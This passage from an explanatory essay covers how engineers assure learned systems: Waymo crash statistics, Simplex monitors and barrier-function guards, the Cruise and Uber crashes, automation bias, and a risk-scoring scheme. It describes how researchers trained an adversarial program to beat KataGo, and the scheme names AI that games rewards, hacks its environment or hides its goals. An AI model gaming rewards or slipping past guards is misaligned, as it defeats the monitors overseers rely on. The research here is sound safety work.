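(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

The exponent is 11 because surviving both periods means surviving eleven times as long. The most pessimistic value of x is about 0.78, which still gives a 96 per cent chance of no failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, without any earlier confidence, the best prediction is about a 50 per cent chance of surviving even another n hours.

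Most of that 96 per cent comes from the engineers' confidence before the test that the system has no faults. If they start with only 10 per cent confidence, the same clean run gives a guarantee of about 16 per cent. This limits what the method can do for a learned component. Developers can measure the errors of a large neural network for recognising road scenes, so nobody could plausibly claim 95 per cent confidence that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think learned components can't at present be understood well enough to support such confidence, and prefer to put simpler, well-understood guards around them. The method suits those guards better than the network.

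Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest releasing a system gradually. If only a few copies run in the first year, engineers may need confidence in just 100,000 hours of operation, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that. If the first year passes without failures, that record supports a larger fleet in the second. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, objects to this practice when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users carry more risk, but consider this acceptable if the engineers had good reason from the start to think the risk tolerable, which again requires evidence other than a clean record.

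### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page of crash data, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas, on surface streets only.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
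|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 the benchmark predicts, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones. The second interval is wider because it is based on only three crashes.

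The benchmark is inexact. Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Geography matters more. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive most, and gets 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the whole urban area, doesn't adjust for unreported crashes, and gets 1.27.

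Waymo took part in much of this research. Its researchers wrote the study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, which covers 127 million miles and adjusts for when and where the cars drive. It found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95 per cent interval 77 to 88) and 90 per cent fewer serious or fatal ones (78 to 100). An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at junctions, where the cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (87 to 99). The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that injury claims were 92 per cent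 lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models.

The most useful check is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, because they work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent (range 60 to 75) below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, partly because nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

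The results varied between cities. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the cars had driven very little. The estimates also quickly become less certain when researchers divide the data. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than for human drivers, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In Waymo's larger and newer data set, the cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers did.

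Even the independent study depends on the company for its mileage, because the United States doesn't require operators to publish it. Other driverless taxi companies publish little or nothing, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can cover every company that files reports. It can't show whether any of them crashes less often. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the current data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

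Waymo called the data "unequivocal" when it announced its latest figures in September 2026. That is close to fair for average injury risk on surface streets in these cities. Estimates of the reduction vary by method, but all of them are large.

The data on deaths are much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would be in 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of being in none. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

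Serious crashes in a new city raise the same problem. Waymo's figures show a 100 per cent reduction in these crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles its cars have driven there. An average human driver would have a 15 per cent chance of having none over that distance. Reductions in more common types of crash can be detected after fewer miles, and Waymo had already found statistically significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles.

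An average over past miles is also weak evidence about a single fault that affects the whole fleet. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A faulty software release could in principle cause that many in a day, and because Waymo's figures pool all its releases, they are little help in estimating how likely such a release is. Crash rates also leave out dangerous acts that don't end in a crash, such as when cars drove past school buses or into construction zones without hitting anything.

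### Beating KataGo

Crash statistics average over the situations that happen to arise. If someone chooses the situations, the average can be badly misleading. The clearest example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any professional.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo, and described the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They kept KataGo fixed while the attacker learned from games against it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker played weaker versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

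The first successful attacker won almost on a technicality. It got KataGo to pass, which can end the game, before KataGo had cleared stones from its territory as the computer scoring rules required. The researchers gave KataGo a defence against this and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of its groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a large part of the board.

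This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won about 72 per cent when KataGo searched much further, examining ten million positions per move. The attacker is otherwise a poor player that human amateurs can beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the ring strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

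A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences. The first, already used by KataGo's developers, was to add positions from the known attack to the program's training. The second was repeated rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. The third was to train a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the old attackers, but newly trained ones won between 78 and 91 per cent of their games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The different type of network also failed, although engineers often hope that a change of design will prevent a shared mistake.

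KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to avoid losing this way. A tester who sampled ordinary games would have measured a loss rate near zero, which would have been accurate for ordinary opponents. For many machines, the failure rate in ordinary use is still the relevant one. River water doesn't adapt to exploit a weakness in a reactor's controller, so engineers can reasonably focus mainly on how often dangerous conditions occur.

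It is the wrong rate to use for a system that faces an opponent, or an optimiser like those that found flaws in simulators and timers. Williams and Yampolskiy's advice to borrow from computer security looks sensible here. Testers can train their own attacker, as these researchers did. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because the next attacker may do better.

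### Equal scores, different behaviour

Test scores can also hide differences between models. Suppose two learned models predict runaway reactions in the reactor, and both score 99 per cent on data from the simulator. Temperature and pressure always rise together in the simulator, so one model has learned to rely on temperature and the other on pressure. Then a relief valve sticks open in the real plant. The reactor heats up while the pressure stays flat, and only the model that relies on temperature gives a warning.

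In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues at Google describe a problem they call underspecification. Many possible models can do equally well on the training data and the test, so neither determines which one training will produce. That may depend on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

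The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only those random numbers. The copies scored almost the same on the usual test, but their scores spread out much more when the researchers blurred the test pictures or changed their contrast. Similarly, the scores of models that detect eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

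This differs from ordinary distribution shift, where a model does worse in new conditions. Here some copies work well in the new conditions and others don't, and developers can't distinguish them with the standard test. They can add tests for particular differences, such as one in which pressure and temperature no longer move together, but someone has to think of each test.

A safety record for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Even if a company retrains the model on nearly the same data and gets the same score, the new version could have learned to rely on a different clue, so the company can't conclude from the score that nothing important has changed.

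### Calm before a burst

The adaptive controllers that Williams and Yampolskiy recall had a related problem. During calm operation, many different models of the plant fitted the controllers' readings equally well, and sudden oscillation followed. Engineers call this oscillation "bursting", and Brian Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985).

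A controller keeps a tank 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. Each minute, the tank keeps 90 per cent of that difference and gains 1 degree for every unit of heat. One unit therefore holds it steady, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The controller doesn't know the values 0.9 and 1, so it estimates them from its readings as a and b. While the tank stays at 10 degrees and the heater at one unit, all the readings give it the same equation:

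10a + b = 10.

The true values satisfy this, but so do a = 0.99 and b = 0.1. Over several weeks, tiny measurement errors can push the estimates from the true values towards this second pair. Nothing visible changes, because the controller supplies one unit of heat with either pair.

Now a disturbance warms the tank by 1 degree, to 11. With the true values, the controller would cut the heat to 0.1 units and return the tank to 10 degrees within a minute. With the drifted values, it applies 8.9 units of cooling, which takes the tank down to 1 degree. It then applies 90.1 units of heat to correct that, which takes the tank up to 91. Each error is nine times the last and in the opposite direction. A real heater would reach its limit before then, but the tank's temperature would still swing violently.

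The varied readings then let the controller recover the true values, and the drift can start over.

This tank went a month, or 43,200 minutes, without a failure. The rule of three would put the failure rate below one per 14,400 minutes, but that figure is worthless here because the danger grew throughout the month. To guard against this kind of error, Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to rule out effects that build up over time before relying on a test record.

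Engineers can prevent bursting by making the controller vary the heat slightly all the time, so that its readings stay informative, or by stopping it from updating its estimates while the signals are quiet. Many neural networks stop learning before release, so they can't drift this way. But a company that keeps retraining a model on its latest data could have a slower version of the problem if those data come from a long, uneventful period.

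## Fallbacks and human supervisors

If engineers can't show by testing that a learned component is safe, they can surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. This approach is standard in control engineering, and Bloomfield and Rushby prefer it for learned components. The learned component runs the machine until a simple check detects approaching danger. Then another controller, a fixed manoeuvre or a person takes over as the fallback. The learned component no longer has to be perfect, but the fallback has to take over in time and bring the machine to a safe state.

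### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. It combines a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional form, in which engineers certify the monitor and the simple controller in advance.

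In the reactor, the learned controller would propose a coolant valve setting every second, and the monitor would read the tank's temperature from its own thermometer. The valve would follow the learned controller until the tank reached a set temperature. The monitor would then disconnect the learned controller, and a conventional one would open the valve fully. It would also stop the inflow of raw material, because strong cooling would otherwise let unreacted material build up in the tank.

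The switch has to come before the tank reaches 90°C. Suppose the tank can warm by at most 0.1°C a second, and the monitor, the valve and the cold water together need 30 seconds to stop the warming. The tank could then gain another

0.1 × 30 = 3°C,

so the monitor has to switch at 87°C or below. Engineers might choose 85°C in case the thermometer reads slightly low.

They also need a rule for switching back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to a neural network, which it retrains to behave more safely. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the usual condition for returning control, that the system is safe and stable again. For the reactor, that might mean the tank has cooled to 75°C. If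 the learned controller got the valve back at 84.9°C, it could immediately warm the tank again, and the two controllers would keep taking over from each other.

Specialists disagree about how much of a fallback system engineers must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires strong proof that the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback all work, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Before its software passes on a command, it checks that a backup plan would keep the system safe afterwards. If the check fails, the software carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though they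 sometimes gave unsafe commands.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of these designs as limiting the learned controller's authority. They don't make the controller easier to verify. Limiting its authority helps with a creative system because the monitor reacts to the tank's temperature, whatever strategy produced it. It also helps with retraining, because the argument for the monitor and the fallback still holds even though the controller's old test record becomes doubtful.

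### A barrier around the braking distance

A Simplex monitor takes away all control at once. A control barrier function is gentler, because it changes the learned controller's commands only as far as safety requires. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may do so. At zero it can't shrink at all, so a system that starts on the safe side stays there.

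Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d. At speed v, with brakes that can slow it by b, it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The margin is whatever is left over:

h = d − v²/2b.

The distance falls at the rate v, and an acceleration a lengthens the stopping distance at the rate va/b, so

dh/dt = −v − va/b.

Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

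The limits below are for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with b at 5 metres per second squared and α at 0.5 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller requests less acceleration than the limit, its command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the limit.

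The guarantee holds only if the figure for the brakes is accurate. On a wet road b might be 3 instead of 5, and the car would then need 67 metres to stop. At 60 metres the filter would still apply half braking, although even full braking could no longer prevent a collision. The error would be in the simple filter that everyone trusted, and the learned controller might have contributed nothing to it.

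Both designs therefore work only if sensors can measure the danger, the model of how it develops is correct, there is time to act, and there is a safe state to retreat to. Aircraft flying towards the ground come close to meeting all of these conditions, which are harder to meet on city streets. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, takes over and performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. Sensors can measure height and speed, engineers know how fast the aircraft can climb, and the air above it is usually clear.

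### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car pulled over because of a safety feature. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software was designed to either pull the car out of traffic or keep it in place after a collision, depending on factors such as the point of impact. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. Cruise later published findings by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, that a map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to detect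 this.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from the investigators' reports. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them as a person's. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a response to impaired motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

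The fallback was neither simple nor independent, because the car chose between moving and staying using the perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The system lost track partly because its laser sensors detected objects poorly close to the car. The wheel-slip check worked better because it measured one physical quantity and didn't have to identify anyone.

A self-driving car falls back to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the name is too strong, since the standard defines the condition only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic usually reduces that risk, but it endangers anyone trapped under the car. Koopman would forbid any movement after a collision until the software has located every nearby pedestrian, and would have the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise recalled the software on 950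 vehicles and said the corrected version would have kept the car still in this case.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Staying put can also be the wrong choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But many confirmation requests came at once, and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed.

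This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next request will take seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. This is a common-cause failure of the fallback, because the workers are as fast and careful as before but the cars all need them at once.

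Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, that mobile networks had failed, and that tow trucks spent hours removing Waymo cars. It warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

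A stationary car is fairly safe for anyone inside it, so each stop could look acceptable on its own. Hundreds of cars stopping together was unsafe, and no monitor on a single car could measure that. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems to describe the cause correctly, but engineers should still include the remote staff when they analyse the fallback.

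Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it relies more on the software and less on those checks.

### Ironies of automation

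Engineers often turn to a person when they can't write a switching rule or find a fixed manoeuvre that is always safe. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest.

Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator gets less practice as the automation improves. An operator taking over also needs time to work out what state the plant is in.

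Bainbridge also points out that if a computer makes a decision because it does so better than people, a person can't reliably judge whether that decision is right. This applies especially to highly skilled narrow AI. A supervisor could tell that the reactor is too hot at 88°C, but would have little basis for judging whether a strange move by a superhuman Go program is a blunder.

### Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline of the crash.

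| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects her, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had introduced the one-second delay before braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second but received no alert when it began.

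After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. In this case it couldn't, so the car slowed gently and hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared for 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 24 mph, although real brakes take part of that time to reach full force. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

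The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also called such long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said Uber had done too little to prevent it. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the operator.

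Bainbridge's account fits this crash well, since the operator was on her second lap of a set route and the car had been in automated mode for 19 minutes. The design made matters worse because each safeguard relied on the other. The software held back its braking because a person was supposed to be watching, but she had little reason to keep watching a car that nearly always drove itself. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention. It also kept Volvo's braking system on and allowed its own software to brake hard to soften a crash. The braking changes are probably more dependable, since they don't require anyone to stay alert.

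### Experiments on over-reliance

People show automation bias when they rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They may overlook a problem that the machine hasn't flagged, as in Tempe, or accept its wrong advice. Most of the recent experiments test for the second kind of error.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

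| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The middle column also deserves attention, because these radiologists gave a wrong rating about 18 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. If a system is right a fraction r of the time, and they treat its suggestions in the same way, their own accuracy will be

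0.823r + 0.455(1 − r).

This is higher than r only when r is below about 72 per cent. If the system were right 99 per cent of the time, the radiologists would be right only about 82 per cent of the time, so their supervision would make results much worse. Real radiologists would probably overrule such a system less often once they knew its record, and the experiment used a simulated product with an unusually high error rate. Still, the calculation shows that a human check can make results worse as well as better, and that it has to improve as the machine does.

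Another experiment found much less over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw an AI recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Answering first may have reduced over-reliance by giving people a view of their own to defend. The study did not test attention during long, uneventful monitoring.

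Automation bias depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four others. Many of the positive results came from online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks, who had little reason to check carefully. The effect was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested such experts. This is encouraging for trained supervisors, although the radiologists were also experts.

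The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure, with some studies finding more reliance on the machine and others less. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing clinicians the reasons for an AI recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

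These results support giving a supervisor a specific question, enough time to answer it and an easy way to say no. The answer can still be wrong. A remote worker in Michigan was asked the right question, whether the school bus ahead of a Waymo car had active signals, and wrongly said that it did not.

### Certifying the guard

If a guard is dependable enough, regulators might rely on it instead of requiring proof that the learned component is safe. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, some specialists heavily verify the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback in order to certify controllers that they can't verify to current standards. This approach is attractive because engineers know how to produce the evidence it requires, since a temperature switch, for example, is much easier to test than a large neural network.

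The argument holds when there is a clear physical limit. The reactor must stay below 90°C whatever the learned controller's objective, and a factory robot must stop if someone opens the gate to its cage. Recognising the danger in such cases is much easier than doing the machine's job. If the guard works, a bad controller only wastes water or stops production.

Even here, engineers can't completely ignore the learned component. A controller that trains with the guard in place may learn to run at the limit, because the guard always stops it from going over. The guard then has to act more often, so it fails more often, as with the reactor's relays. Engineers can discourage this by penalizing the controller in training whenever the guard steps in, and they can count the guard's interventions once the plant is running.

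The argument fails when harm depends on context. Pulling over was safe or dangerous depending on whether someone lay under the car, and checking for that takes much the same perception as driving. The problem is even clearer for a system that looks for tumours. Its worst error is to miss one, and a guard that could reliably spot missed tumours would be a better detector than the system itself. The system that designs molecules is an intermediate case, because a filter can block known poisons but has no measurable boundary for molecules that are toxic in new ways.

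Many machines have both kinds of hazard, so engineers may have to make a separate safety argument for each. In a driverless car, a simple guard can enforce the braking distance to anything solid ahead without identifying it. The guard can't determine whether a row of cones closes the lane or whether a bus is letting children off. For those decisions, developers still need evidence about the learned component.

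## Accidents from interacting automated systems

A guard on one machine can't prevent harm that arises from how machines interact, such as the jam of waiting Waymo cars in San Francisco. Sociologists had a theory of such accidents decades before driverless cars, and Williams and Yampolskiy based half of their 2021 method for assessing AI systems on that theory.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run them. The parts of such a system interact in complex ways, so operators can't foresee or quickly understand how one part affects another. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack to absorb a disturbance as it spreads.

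The reactor's engineers could create both properties by trying to save fuel. Suppose they preheat the raw material with warm water leaving the cooling jacket. If the tank runs hot, the water leaves hotter, the raw material arrives warmer and the tank heats up further. An operator who sees the temperature climb may suspect the valve or the pump, although both are working. Storing an hour's supply of raw material between the preheater and the tank would loosen the coupling and give the operator time to find the cause.

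Perrow placed whole industries on these two scales.

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Chemical plants, nuclear power, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

Perrow was pessimistic about remedies. An extra safety device adds interactions of its own, and even an extra instrument can confuse operators. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the operators' confusion. Reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem either, because tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to deal with surprises. Perrow thought an organisation couldn't have both.

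### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers pointed to organisations that run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to high-reliability theory, these organisations put safety first, keep spare capacity, train constantly (often in simulators) and encourage everyone to watch for trouble. They also avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions while training everyone in the same goals and habits.

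The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because Perrow's sets no time limit within which an accident must happen. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia made this point in 2009 while trying to reconcile the theories, and Williams and Yampolskiy rely on their work. Shrivastava and colleagues picture each safeguard as a slice of cheese with moving holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If a plant has four independent safeguards and each is out of action on 1 per cent of days, all four will be out together on one day in 100 million, or about once every 270,000 years. The people running the plant may therefore have no practical reason to worry about an accident that is inevitable in theory.

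Safeguards don't stay that reliable. Scott Snook, who studied a 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, described "practical drift", in which daily practice slowly departs from written procedure. People keep taking shortcuts because they save time and nothing bad follows. If drift raises the share of days on which each safeguard is out from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, all four will be out together about once in 27 years. The danger is greatest when an emergency requires everyone to work closely together by procedures they no longer follow.

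This account is plausible but hard to test. If a reliable organisation has an accident, a defender of high-reliability theory can say that the organisation had already drifted and no longer counted as reliable. The theory would be more useful if someone could measure the drift beforehand, for example by counting how often the reactor's operators silence an alarm without checking the tank.

### Williams and Yampolskiy's method

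Williams and Yampolskiy turn these ideas into a scoring scheme and add scales for the AI itself. An assessor first asks whether people could step in before a malfunction becomes an accident, which depends on four things:

- Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours).
- Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings anyone can follow.
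- Human attention is the time an operator spends watching each day when nothing seems wrong, or the interval between checks.
- Correctability runs from 0, where nobody can correct a failure, to 5, where correcting it is trivial.

The assessor then lists the targets, meaning the things the AI's output affects. The reactor controller's targets could be the valve, the water flow or the reaction itself, and Williams and Yampolskiy advise choosing several, at different scales. For each target, the assessor estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person controls it. This estimate is meant as an upper limit, and they expect most accidents to do far less harm because they found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents they reviewed in a public database.

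Two tables follow for each target. The first rates the risk of a system accident, in Perrow's sense, as low, medium, high or catastrophic.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The second combines the energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. The letter gives the amount of damage, from low (L) to catastrophic (C). The number shows how far the victims are from the system: 1 for its operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for bystanders and 4 for future generations.

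| Energy | Small knowledge gap | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

Four further scales describe the AI, whatever it is connected to. Level 3 is for humans and for a hypothetical general AI.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Escape potential | Likeness to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows explicit rules | Has no goal | None | None |
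| 1 | Runs a limited, well-understood optimisation | Optimises towards a simple goal | May meet the goal in an unwanted way | Has a name or a human shape |
| 2 | Pursues goals by interacting repeatedly with an environment | Finds subgoals and may game its reward | Seeks ways to hack its environment | Speaks or moves in a lifelike way |
| 3 | Acts on its own motivation | Can hide its goals and seek to improve itself | Can break through most security | Can pass for a person in any conversation |

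Finally, a set of rules converts the scores into safeguards.

| Finding | Recommended safeguard |
|---|---|
| Very short delay, with poor observability or little attention | Monitoring, unless the effects are trivial |
| Low correctability, and the system can't go offline | A backup that doesn't use AI |
| System accident risk of medium or above | Less complexity around the AI, and more central control |
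| Significant possible damage to bystanders or future generations | An ethics committee |
| High maximum damage | Conventional safeguards and human oversight |
| Level 2 or above on any AI scale | Security measures suited to a weak human adversary, staff training and an ethics board |
| Level 3, or a prospect of reaching it | Isolation from networks, strict rules for contact, an ethics board and advice from AI safety experts |

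### Scoring a trading program

Suppose a pension fund uses a program to sell large shareholdings in small pieces. The program's developers trained it by trial and error to get the best price. With the market as the target, one assessor's scores might look like this.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Milliseconds | Orders reach the exchange almost at once |
| Observability | 2 | Staff see the orders but not what led to them |
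| Human attention | 6 hours a day | One trader watches several programs |
| Correctability | 3 | Staff can stop the program but can't take back its trades |
| Maximum damage | $200 million | An adversary sells $1 billion of shares at 20 per cent below their value |
| System accident risk | Catastrophic | High coupling, complex interactions |
| Damage to others | L2 | Low energy, medium knowledge gap |
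| Autonomy and goal complexity | 2 and 2 | It learned by trial and error |
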